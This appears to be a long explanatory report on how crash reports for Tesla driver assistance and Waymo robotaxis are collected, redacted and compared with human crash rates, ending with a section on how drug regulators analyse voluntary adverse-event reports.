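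*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 in which a Tesla had stopped in a live freeway lane. On Interstate 4 in Florida, a truck clipped a stationary Model 3 and pushed it into a second truck. On the Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona, a pickup hit another stationary Model 3 from behind shortly after 3 a.m. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports list the car's speed as zero and its driver-assistance engagement status as verified.

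Florida's highway patrol had said it did not know why the car stopped, and local news reports had not mentioned driver assistance. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* linked the crash to driver assistance by matching the place, month, model and time in the redacted report with those in the police account.

Electrek suggests that the car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a known problem with Autopilot, or that the driver may have fallen ill while the system held the car in its lane. These explanations have very different implications for safety, and the public fields don't show which is correct. The 30-second rule also adds uncertainty, because a system can be reported as engaged even if it switched off shortly before the impact.

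Another case shows that a redacted report can still reveal something new. In May 2026, a Model 3 crashed into the pool complex of a park in Clute, Texas, and its driver died. Police suspected a medical emergency and did not mention driver assistance. Tesla's report gave a speed of 104 mph and confirmed that its driver-assistance system was engaged. Electrek acknowledged that Tesla's software wouldn't normally drive at that speed on such a street, so the driver may have pressed the accelerator involuntarily. Without the order, people outside Tesla might not have known to ask whether the system contributed to the crash.

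Tesla says the redacted details are confidential business information, and the federal judge in the Washington Post's lawsuit agreed for software versions and crash narratives. Tesla had argued that competitors could use the details to judge how well each version of its software performs. They probably could, but the redactions matter because safety researchers could use the details for the same purpose.

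NHTSA can read the full reports, so it can still find defects, but the redactions prevent anyone else from checking whether it has missed one. Electrek notes that only a few automakers redact their reports this way, so a description of a crash can't always be a trade secret.

### Investigations that used the reports

The order has been most useful in helping NHTSA find crashes that nobody else would have reported. The clearest example is the investigation of FSD in poor visibility, which the order's reports prompted. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four reported crashes, which could not establish a crash rate for the 2.4 million cars involved but were enough to reveal a possible fault. By March 2026 it had nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had found that FSD often failed to recognise that its cameras were impaired until immediately before impact. It then upgraded the case to an engineering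 analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall.

The Autopilot investigation, by contrast, began after Teslas ran into emergency vehicles at the roadside. NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes, 510 of them reported under the order. It had analyzed the other 446 earlier and in more detail. In 109 frontal crashes from that group, it had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. For the 510 crashes reported under the order, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and some video and logs, which supported similar conclusions.

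NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings, and when the agency closed the investigation it opened another to check whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) gives the sources of the 467 crashes that remained after it had set aside irrelevant and unclear ones. The table compares them with those in two investigations of FSD:

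| Source of the reports | Autopilot and driver attention (closed 2024) | FSD in poor visibility (March 2026) | FSD and traffic laws (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' complaints | 12 | 0 | 44 |
| The order and the media | 421 | 7 | 14 |
| Manufacturer | 259 | 2 | 0 |
| Early warning reports of deaths and injuries | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total without duplicates | 467 | 9 | 58 |

In the Autopilot case, owners' complaints and early warning reports together covered at most 22 of the 467 crashes, or under 5%. Tesla supplied information on many more, but NHTSA had to know of a possible problem before it could ask for that information. Owners may not realise that the automation was at fault, and those who are killed or seriously injured may be unable to complain.

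### Who reported FSD's traffic violations

Complaints were much more useful when NHTSA investigated whether FSD breaks traffic laws. It opened the investigation in October 2025 after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights, entered opposing lanes and gone straight ahead from turn-only lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) draws on 44 complaints from owners, about three-quarters of the total, along with 11 reports under the order and 3 media reports.

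The mandated reports described more serious events. Only 3 of the 44 complaints involved a crash, compared with 11 of the other 14 reports. Those 14 include the three media articles NHTSA cites, from MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes, and the order covers only crashes, so all 11 crashes were presumably reported under the order. Someone who relied only on mandated reports would have known about most of the crashes but not how often drivers described the same mistakes without a crash, while the complaints alone would have shown mainly near misses and might have made the problem seem less dangerous.

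For red-light violations alone, NHTSA had 18 complaints, a media report and six crashes reported under the order, four of which injured people. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there. Signal detection should work this way, because an engineer can go to a particular intersection and look for the cause.

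Neither source shows how often FSD runs red lights. At the rate in the owners' log for version 13.2, the 1.9 billion FSD miles on Tesla's dashboard would include about four million critical disengagements. Most would not involve traffic lights, and the log's rate is uncertain, but 44 complaints must be a tiny share of the times drivers thought FSD had done something unsafe. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency had 62 complaints, 14 mandated reports and 4 media reports by December. The increase could reflect more violations or just publicity about the investigation.

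In 2022, Koopman told Streetsblog USA that NHTSA should take a more systematic approach and collect data whenever an automated car makes a mistake, which could include every time driver assistance runs a red light. But in 2026 the agency declined to require reports of near misses because of the burden on companies. Reporting every red light violation would also require the software to recognise that it had run the light, and software that could do this reliably might not have run it in the first place.

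NHTSA can still ask a company for mileage once it has opened an investigation. In its December letter, it asked Tesla how many miles FSD-equipped cars had driven each month, split by whether the system was on. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 February to answer, five weeks after the original deadline, after Tesla cited the holidays and its other work. The agency does not routinely publish such answers, so outsiders may never see the crash rate.

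The public can read more about the complaints than about the crashes. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists all 44 complaints by number so anyone can look them up, while Tesla redacts its crash narratives.

### What Consumer Reports and carmakers want to change

In 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on keeping the order for another three years. Consumer Reports (2026) supported this but wanted companies to redact less, arguing that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

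Consumer Reports also proposed that any company with the technical ability to monitor its vehicles should have a duty to identify and report crashes. This would make makers A and B in the example above more comparable, and companies would no longer benefit from not knowing about crashes. Ford, for example, learned of two fatal crashes weeks late, although it was already collecting data from its cars to see how its BlueCruise driver assistance performed. The NTSB found that Ford had never designed its data collection to meet the order's requirements.

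NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that it already covers information from any source. But the definition applies only to information a company has received, so this doesn't answer Consumer Reports' objection about information that a company could receive but doesn't collect.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the industry, wanted NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports. It argued that crash counts without mileage are of little use for analysis, and that complaints and early warning reports would still give the agency robust data. It is right that such counts are of little use for comparisons. But the Autopilot investigation is strong evidence against the second claim, because complaints and early warning reports would have supplied very few of the crashes that led to the recall.

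The alliance's complaint about the burden of reporting has more merit. NHTSA assumes each report takes two hours and estimates a total of 19,208 hours a year for all companies, or about ten full-time employees. The alliance replied that companies must review every crash they hear of, including those they never report. It counted about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year under the older rules. Spending an hour on each would nearly double NHTSA's estimate. The total would still be modest for an industry of this size, but it will grow as more cars have Level 2 systems. The alliance estimates that about a quarter of new models had them in 2021 and half in 2025.

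The alliance also wanted a crash to count only if the system had been on within five seconds of it, to match an international regulation that applies in Europe. NHTSA kept its 30-second limit to allow for confused handovers between car and driver. In 55 crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, the driver seemed to have switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on. The crash came less than five seconds later in 43 of these cases. A five-second rule could therefore have excluded up to 12 crashes in which the driver may have believed that the car was still steering.

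NHTSA rejected requests to make companies report mileage. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a source of "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said that requiring mileage would change the order's focus and add to its burden. Reporting mileage would be little extra work for a company like Tesla, which already publishes it by road type. It could be considerable work for a company without telematics, but the agency could have required mileage only from companies that collect it.

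### The order's legal status

The order also depends on the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which the White House budget office (OMB) must approve any collection of information from the public. If a collection lacks a valid approval number, nobody has to respond to it. NHTSA obtained a six-month emergency approval in 2021, and OMB granted a three-year approval on 6 March 2023.

NHTSA published *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on 4 March 2026, two days before the third anniversary of that approval, asking to extend a "currently approved" collection. The agency then had to allow 60 days for comments. When it applied to OMB in late May, it asked to reinstate a "previously approved" collection. The change of wording suggests that the approval had lapsed, which could have given a company grounds to refuse to report. Tesla, at least, still reported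 the fatal crash in Clute on 20 May.

NHTSA asked OMB to reinstate the collection for three years with the June 2025 requirements unchanged. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The alliance had argued that requirements covering most new cars should go through rulemaking, in which the public can comment on a draft. The agency has said it will continue to consider the 30-second rule as it prepares the regulation, and commenters could again ask for mileage and fewer redactions.

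## Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive in each city with no human driver, which the federal order leaves out. It also lists its crashes by their federal report numbers, so anyone can look up a crash, see how Waymo classified it and recalculate the rate. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage.

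The human baseline for Waymo's crash rate should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human record, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. Waymo illustrates the difference with national figures for 2022, when 5.9 million police-reported crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make it look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

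### Waymo's own studies

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison Waymo's researchers have published. It covers the 56.7 million driverless miles the fleet had driven through January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and built human benchmarks from police records and state mileage data. They matched the benchmarks to Waymo's cities, road types and vehicle type, and sorted the crashes into 11 groups.

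The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer such collisions with a reported injury (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, as were single-vehicle crashes. None of the 11 crash groups had a statistically significant increase.

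The latest figures on Waymo's safety page cover 271.3 million miles in five cities, through June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than the benchmark, which implies it had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Based on the Poisson limits for a count of 3, the true reduction could be from 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a crash as unknown if it can't obtain the report in time.

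The injury benchmark includes an estimate of crashes that human drivers never reported. NHTSA's researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo's benchmark is nearly 50% higher than the police-reported rate. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Some adjustment is reasonable, since Waymo reports practically every injury and human drivers don't. But the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

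In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries because of its cars. The figure is the number of injury crashes expected from human drivers minus the number Waymo had, assuming each crash would have injured at least one person. That assumption is cautious, but 841 is a central estimate, not a minimum. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the estimate falls to about 510.

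### How the insurers' institute selected 64 crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started from every federal report on a Level 4 vehicle from July 2021 to December 2024 and narrowed them down:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Records filed with NHTSA | 1,692 |
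| Distinct incidents | 977 |
| Remaining after exclusions | 736 |
| Possibly reportable to police | 159 |
| Of these, involving a Waymo vehicle | 89 |
| Of these, with no human driver in the car | 64 |

Many records were duplicates. Companies filed updates on the same crash, and General Motors reported each Cruise crash a second time because the order named both companies. The researchers then excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. Two more had no usable description.

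The hardest step was matching the reporting thresholds. The robotaxi reports from those years include even trivial contact, while human drivers in California and Texas only have to report property damage above $1,000, and often don't. Teoh and colleagues couldn't use repair costs to decide which incidents were comparable, because a light knock can break an expensive sensor. Instead, they read each description and asked whether "a reasonable person [would] have reported this incident to police" if the car had no such sensors and no company name on its side.

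Three researchers judged whether each incident was reportable, answering yes, maybe or no. They always answered yes if an airbag deployed, but not if the only evidence was that a person complained of pain and then left the scene. When no two of them agreed on a case, they discussed it until at least two did. They answered yes for 80 incidents and maybe for 79, and counted both groups as possibly reportable.

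The baseline crash rate for human drivers is the number of police-reported crashes in the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, divided by federal estimates of the miles driven there. It excludes freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in the years studied.

### The result by city

Waymo had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06 per million miles, based on 901,525 crashed vehicles in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

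| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Most of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while most human miles were elsewhere, which could have distorted the overall comparison. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the human baseline only from 4.06 to 3.84. Waymo's rate is 67% below this adjusted baseline.

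The Austin result is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so it provides almost no evidence about whether Waymo's cars were worse there. The Poisson limits for the true rate are about 0.4 and 13 crashes per million miles. (The IIHS press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives the difference as 4%, because of rounding.) Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its safety page puts injury crashes there 84% below its benchmark.

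San Francisco has enough crashes for a meaningful comparison, but the human baseline there is doubtful. Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in the city, while Waymo's safety page gives 6.71. Unreported crashes explain little of that gap. Adjusting Teoh and colleagues' rates for them comes close to Waymo's benchmarks in Phoenix (1.96 and 1.95) and Los Angeles (2.54 and 2.49), but raises the San Francisco rate only to 1.87.

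The remaining difference is probably mostly geographical. The institute's baseline covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, but Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco County. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and crash rates are generally higher on dense city streets. Waymo's approach suits San Francisco better, so the institute's 35% probably understates Waymo's advantage there. Against a baseline of 1.87, Waymo's current injury rate in the city would be 64% lower instead of 90%.

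### How the definition reverses the result

Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the institute's final sample, and the researchers judged 308 of them too minor for a reasonable person to report. Counting all 372 gives a very different result:

| Incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Reportable or maybe reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
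| All | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

Every row uses the same cars, miles and human baseline. The last row is a bad comparison because it compares every collision involving a Waymo car, however minor, with only those human crashes that were reported to the police. A newspaper would get this result if it divided the number of federal reports by Waymo's mileage without reading the reports.

California still counts every contact, however minor. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 201 Waymo collisions over 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million. The previous quarter had 291 collisions over fewer miles, or about 10 per million. These figures can help track how the rate of minor contacts changes, but they aren't comparable with police-reported crashes either.

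### Whether the coding can be trusted

Teoh and colleagues say their study's main limitation may be that their coding was subjective. But they also say that they included the "maybe" cases to be conservative and that studies using other methods have had similar results.

Only a large error would overturn the researchers' conclusion. Human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. For Waymo to have had as many, the researchers would have had to misjudge 139 of the 308 incidents they dismissed, or 45%. Smaller errors are quite possible and would change the 68% figure.

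The researchers also compared their judgements with the federal data's notes of police involvement, such as an investigation by a police agency. They found such notes for 68% of the incidents they had coded as reportable, 42% of those coded as maybe and 16% of the rest. They concluded that their method was conservative, since it counted many crashes in which the police had apparently not been involved.

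That conclusion doesn't account for the size of the last group. Across all companies, police were involved in 16% of the 577 incidents coded as not reportable, or about 92. Adding those from the other two groups brings the total to about 180, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. If the same percentages held for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of the 372 incidents, or 1.66 per million miles, which is 59% below the human rate. Even this rate may be too high, because police involvement doesn't always lead to a report in a state database. But the 59% reduction is close to the 55% that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found for police-reported crashes in an earlier Waymo study over 7.1 million miles.

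Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, later repeated the institute's coding with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, using written rules for deciding what a reasonable person would report. The model classed 26.8% of incidents as reportable or maybe reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would be about 1.59 per million, or 61% below the human rate.

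The model's classifications were not fully reliable. They changed in about 18% of cases when Jang edited descriptions in ways that should not have mattered, such as renaming the company. The descriptions also omitted relevant information. Among incidents for which the company had named a police agency elsewhere in the report, the model classed 46% as not reportable because the description never mentioned the police. The human coders read the same company-written descriptions, nearly all of which contained redactions.

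The wording can also affect who appears to be at fault. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Jang attributes this difference to the companies' framing. Teoh and colleagues judged from the descriptions that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. That finding deserves more caution than the crash rate, which includes every crash regardless of fault.

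### Human crashes that nobody reported

The human rate of 4.06 includes only crashes reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues did not estimate how many went unreported. Instead, they tried to exclude Waymo incidents that a reasonable person would not have reported. Real drivers may not report a crash because they want to protect their insurance premiums. If they report fewer crashes than the reasonable person would, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

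Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo cites a study of 25 million driverless miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re, done in collaboration with Waymo. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Koopman had objected that Tesla compares its new cars with an older national fleet, but the age of the cars evidently explains little of the gap for Waymo. However, the claims were for liability to other people, so they mostly measure crashes for which someone blamed Waymo, and a fleet that other drivers often hit could still have a low claim rate.

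The institute's figures for rear-end crashes suggest that Waymo's cars are not hit from behind unusually often. They were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers were, based on 13 crashes, though the interval just includes no difference. If abrupt braking by Waymo's cars were causing many of these crashes, the rate should have been higher than the human one. Waymo's cars also ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often, though this is based on only two crashes. On Waymo's safety page, rear-end collisions make up 88 of roughly 183 injury crashes and show one of the smallest reductions, 48%.

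### Cars with nobody in them

A driverless car on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside who could be hurt. In the institute's sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Someone was hurt, or may have been, in 6 of those crashes and in 15 of the 33 involving occupied cars. If the empty cars had carried people, and injuries had been as frequent as in the crashes of occupied cars, the number of such crashes would have risen from 21 to about 29. A proportional increase in Waymo's injury rate, from 0.28 to about 0.39 per million miles, would still leave it 74% below the human rate of 1.49, compared with the published difference of 81%.

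Jang found that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human driving in how often a fairly severe crash injures someone. Of these crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore partly explain why a driverless crash is less likely to injure someone, but they don't explain why there are fewer crashes.

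Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car and that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is as large as the reduction in injuries, which is good evidence that the lower injury rate is not due to cars driving empty.

Waymo's crash rate per mile also includes miles driven without a rider, which someone driving their own car to work doesn't add. According to Hubbard, these made up 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. If the same share applied to all of Waymo's driving, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become about 1.29 per million miles with a rider, which is 66% below the human benchmark instead of 82%. The adjustment would be smaller for someone who would otherwise have taken an Uber, because human ride-hail drivers also travel between passengers.

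Waymo argues that its service could increase crashes overall only by raising total mileage by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. This arithmetic is wrong, and it understates Waymo's case for trips that replace human driving. At 18% of the human injury rate, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile they replaced before injuries rose. But for trips that people would otherwise have made by train or not at all, every mile adds some risk.

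### Different roads and different hours

About 48% of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where human drivers had about a fifth of theirs. Waymo's cars may therefore have driven on slower streets, where crashes tend to be less severe. The researchers could not correct for this because neither Waymo nor the government publishes mileage by speed limit.

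Time of day may bias the comparison in the other direction. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Robotaxis presumably carry many people home at night, when human crash rates are higher, so a human baseline for those hours would probably be higher. Waymo says its benchmark can't adjust for this because the public mileage data are annual averages.

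The human mileage is also an estimate, and some of its changes look suspicious. Between 2023 and 2024, the federal mileage estimate for Phoenix fell by 18% while the number of crashed vehicles hardly changed, which raised the human crash rate from 4.56 to 5.55. The mileage estimate for San Francisco rose by 29%. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in state reporting, but found that these shifts made no substantive difference to their conclusions.

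A baseline of all drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below this baseline does not make a fleet "safe", and that how Waymo compares with how well a person could drive is a legitimate but separate question. Professional drivers would be a stricter baseline. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber and other ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as a baseline, though Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator. Waymo says there is still no public data on such drivers that covers a wide range of crash outcomes.

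### Deaths and the company's mileage

The institute found no fatal crashes involving the Level 4 vehicles it studied, but 50 million miles is too few to conclude much. At the human rate in the same cities, Waymo's cars would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes, with about a one in three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would give about six. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it combines them with serious injuries. But publishing the number of fatal crashes separately would be informative, because by the institute's baseline a count of zero or one would now be significantly below the human rate, while a count of three would not.

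The mileage figure comes from Waymo, and neither its researchers nor the institute had an independent measurement. An ordinary mistake would not change the conclusion. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, its crash rate would be about 65% below the human rate instead of 68%. With 64 crashes, Waymo would match the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. An auditor could check the mileage total against odometer readings from a sample of cars.

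### What the institute wants to change

Teoh and colleagues consider their own method unsustainable, because researchers can't keep reading every description as fleets grow. The June 2025 amendment will remove many trivial incidents, but other problems remain. The institute wants NHTSA to make these changes:

- require each company to report its mileage every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising;
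- mark one record per crash as the most complete and current;
- prohibit companies from redacting a whole description;
- use standard codes for damage, crash type and injury, matching those in other federal crash databases;
- record whether the automation, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving immediately before impact.

The last change would resolve an ambiguity in the present data, because the federal form does not distinguish a person who steers the car remotely from one who only gives it guidance. Cruise reported that its driverless cars had a remote operator, while Waymo reported none, although it also has remote staff who guide its cars. A search for reports with no operator therefore returns almost only Waymo crashes.

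Jang's work suggests that duplicates may be less of a problem than the institute believed. Teoh and colleagues wrote that the field for linking reports of the same crash works only within a single company. Jang found that the field already linked hundreds of reports filed by different companies and missed only 5 pairs among 2,668 incidents. Requiring companies to report mileage would be more valuable than improving how duplicates are linked. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the results showed that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present system could not monitor a large expansion (as quoted by IIHS).

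### Tesla's robotaxis and the missing denominator

Tesla must report crashes of its robotaxis under the same order, but unlike Waymo, it does not routinely publish their driverless mileage. The FSD miles on its safety pages come from customers' cars with a supervising driver, so they can't be used to calculate the robotaxis' crash rate. Calculating that rate requires an estimate of the robotaxis' mileage, usually based on the size of the fleet and how far each car might travel in a day.

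An invented example shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose a robotaxi service in Austin has 10 police-reportable crashes in a year. The institute puts the human rate there at 3.48 per million miles.

| Assumed fleet | Assumed miles per car per day | Miles in a year | Crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cars | 50 | 0.9 million | 11.0 | 3.1 times as many |
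| 50 cars | 100 | 1.8 million | 5.5 | 1.6 times as many |
| 100 cars | 100 | 3.7 million | 2.7 | 21% fewer |

Someone counting cars from the street could find any of the three assumptions reasonable, but the conclusions range from a dangerous service to one that is better than the average driver. Also counting minor contacts would add a second error. Waymo's driverless cars had nearly six reported incidents for every one that the institute thought a person might have reported to the police. Under the first assumption, a service with the same mix of incidents could appear to have almost 20 times the human crash rate, when its rate for comparable crashes was about three times the human rate.

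Cruise's record shows the same problem with real crashes. The institute counted 41 possibly reportable crashes of Cruise's driverless cars, 32 of them in San Francisco, but did not calculate a rate because it had no suitable mileage data. For those 32 crashes to match the human rate in San Francisco, Cruise would have needed to drive about 13 million miles there.

Researchers can compare the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have without knowing how far either group drove, so they can include companies that publish no mileage. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. But a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so this comparison can't show whether Tesla's robotaxis are safer or more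 dangerous than human drivers.

California already collects mileage and collision data from robotaxi companies, so Hubbard could calculate Waymo's crash rate there for a single quarter. If Tesla published the same figures for Austin, split by whether a person was supervising the car, outsiders would no longer have to guess its fleet's mileage.

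## How drug regulators use voluntary reports

Drug regulators have relied for decades on reports that, like the crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis, come without any measure of exposure. In the United States, patients, doctors and pharmacists can voluntarily report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but manufacturers must report the ones they learn of. The federal regulation *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* gives a company 15 days to report an event that is serious and missing from the drug's label. Companies must report other events quarterly for three years after approval and annually after that. A company must report an event even if it doubts that the drug was responsible, and the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval if the company fails to report.

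Until March 2026, these reports went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) database. FDA is now merging it with six other databases, which together took in about 6 million reports a year on products from vaccines to pet food. On the new system's public dashboard, FDA warns that the reports "cannot be used to estimate the incidence (occurrence rates) of the events reported". Some reports are duplicates, and the patient's illness or another drug may have caused the event.

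### How much goes unreported

In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared voluntary reports with the side effects found by closer monitoring. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. This range is too wide for a regulator to reliably estimate the true number of cases from the number of reports. If a regulator received 100 reports, the true number would be about 1,700 if 94% of cases went unreported, but about 560 at 82% and 5,000 at 98%.

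Doctors don't reliably report even very severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file. To estimate the true number of cases, one would multiply the number of reported cases by 25 for the Canadian data and by 1.4 for the Australian centre.

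In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* (2022), 38% of 132 health professionals said they had not always reported reactions they suspected. Other reactions go unreported because nobody suspects the drug. Of the 55 respondents who had never filed a report, 43 said they would have done so if they had ever suspected a reaction, but the survey can't show how many reactions they failed to recognize.

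### Reports after a drug is in the news

Publicity can quickly change the number of reports. In 2017 New Zealand's drug-funding agency switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Newspapers covered complaints about it in early 2018, and the country's largest television news broadcaster covered them from September. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that the national monitoring centre received 6 reports a month before any coverage, about 25 during the newspaper stories and 79 during the television coverage. The switch had happened the year before, so a sudden rise in users is unlikely to explain the increase.

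Viewers of the second television item heard that more than 200 people had reported adverse reactions. Publicity had already inflated this count, and broadcasting it probably prompted more reports.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects feel them or blame the medicine for ordinary symptoms. But some patients may have had real symptoms for months and learned from the news that they could report them, and the counts can't distinguish between these explanations. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the bulletins mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month, but reports of dizziness, which the bulletins didn't mention, also rose, from 0.2 to 7 a month.

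### Comparing reports with other reports

Regulators who don't know how many people take a drug can still ask whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of its reports. This is called disproportionality analysis. It sorts reports into a two-by-two table:

| | Side effect of interest | All other side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a | b |
| Comparison drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) tested it on British reports about 15 new drugs, using all the drugs in the database for comparison. They counted a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Of the 481 signals they found, 70% were known side effects,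 13% probably came from the disease being treated, and 17% (about 80) needed further evaluation. The method can evidently detect real side effects, although known ones are easier to find because doctors look for them.

Recent European reports on two weight-loss drugs provide a real example. Scavone, Cerasuolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide*, counted reports from 2021 to 2025 in which the patient was taking the drug to manage weight:

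| | Suicide or self-injury | Everything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide (Wegovy) | 141 | 9,282 | 9,423 |
| Tirzepatide (Zepbound) | 47 | 8,313 | 8,360 |

Suicide or self-injury appears in 1.50% of the semaglutide reports and 0.56% of the tirzepatide reports, so the PRR is 2.66. Scavone and colleagues used a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, which is (a/b) / (c/d). Its value here is 2.69, with a 95% interval of 1.91 to 3.83. The two measures are nearly equal when the side effect is a small share of all reports.

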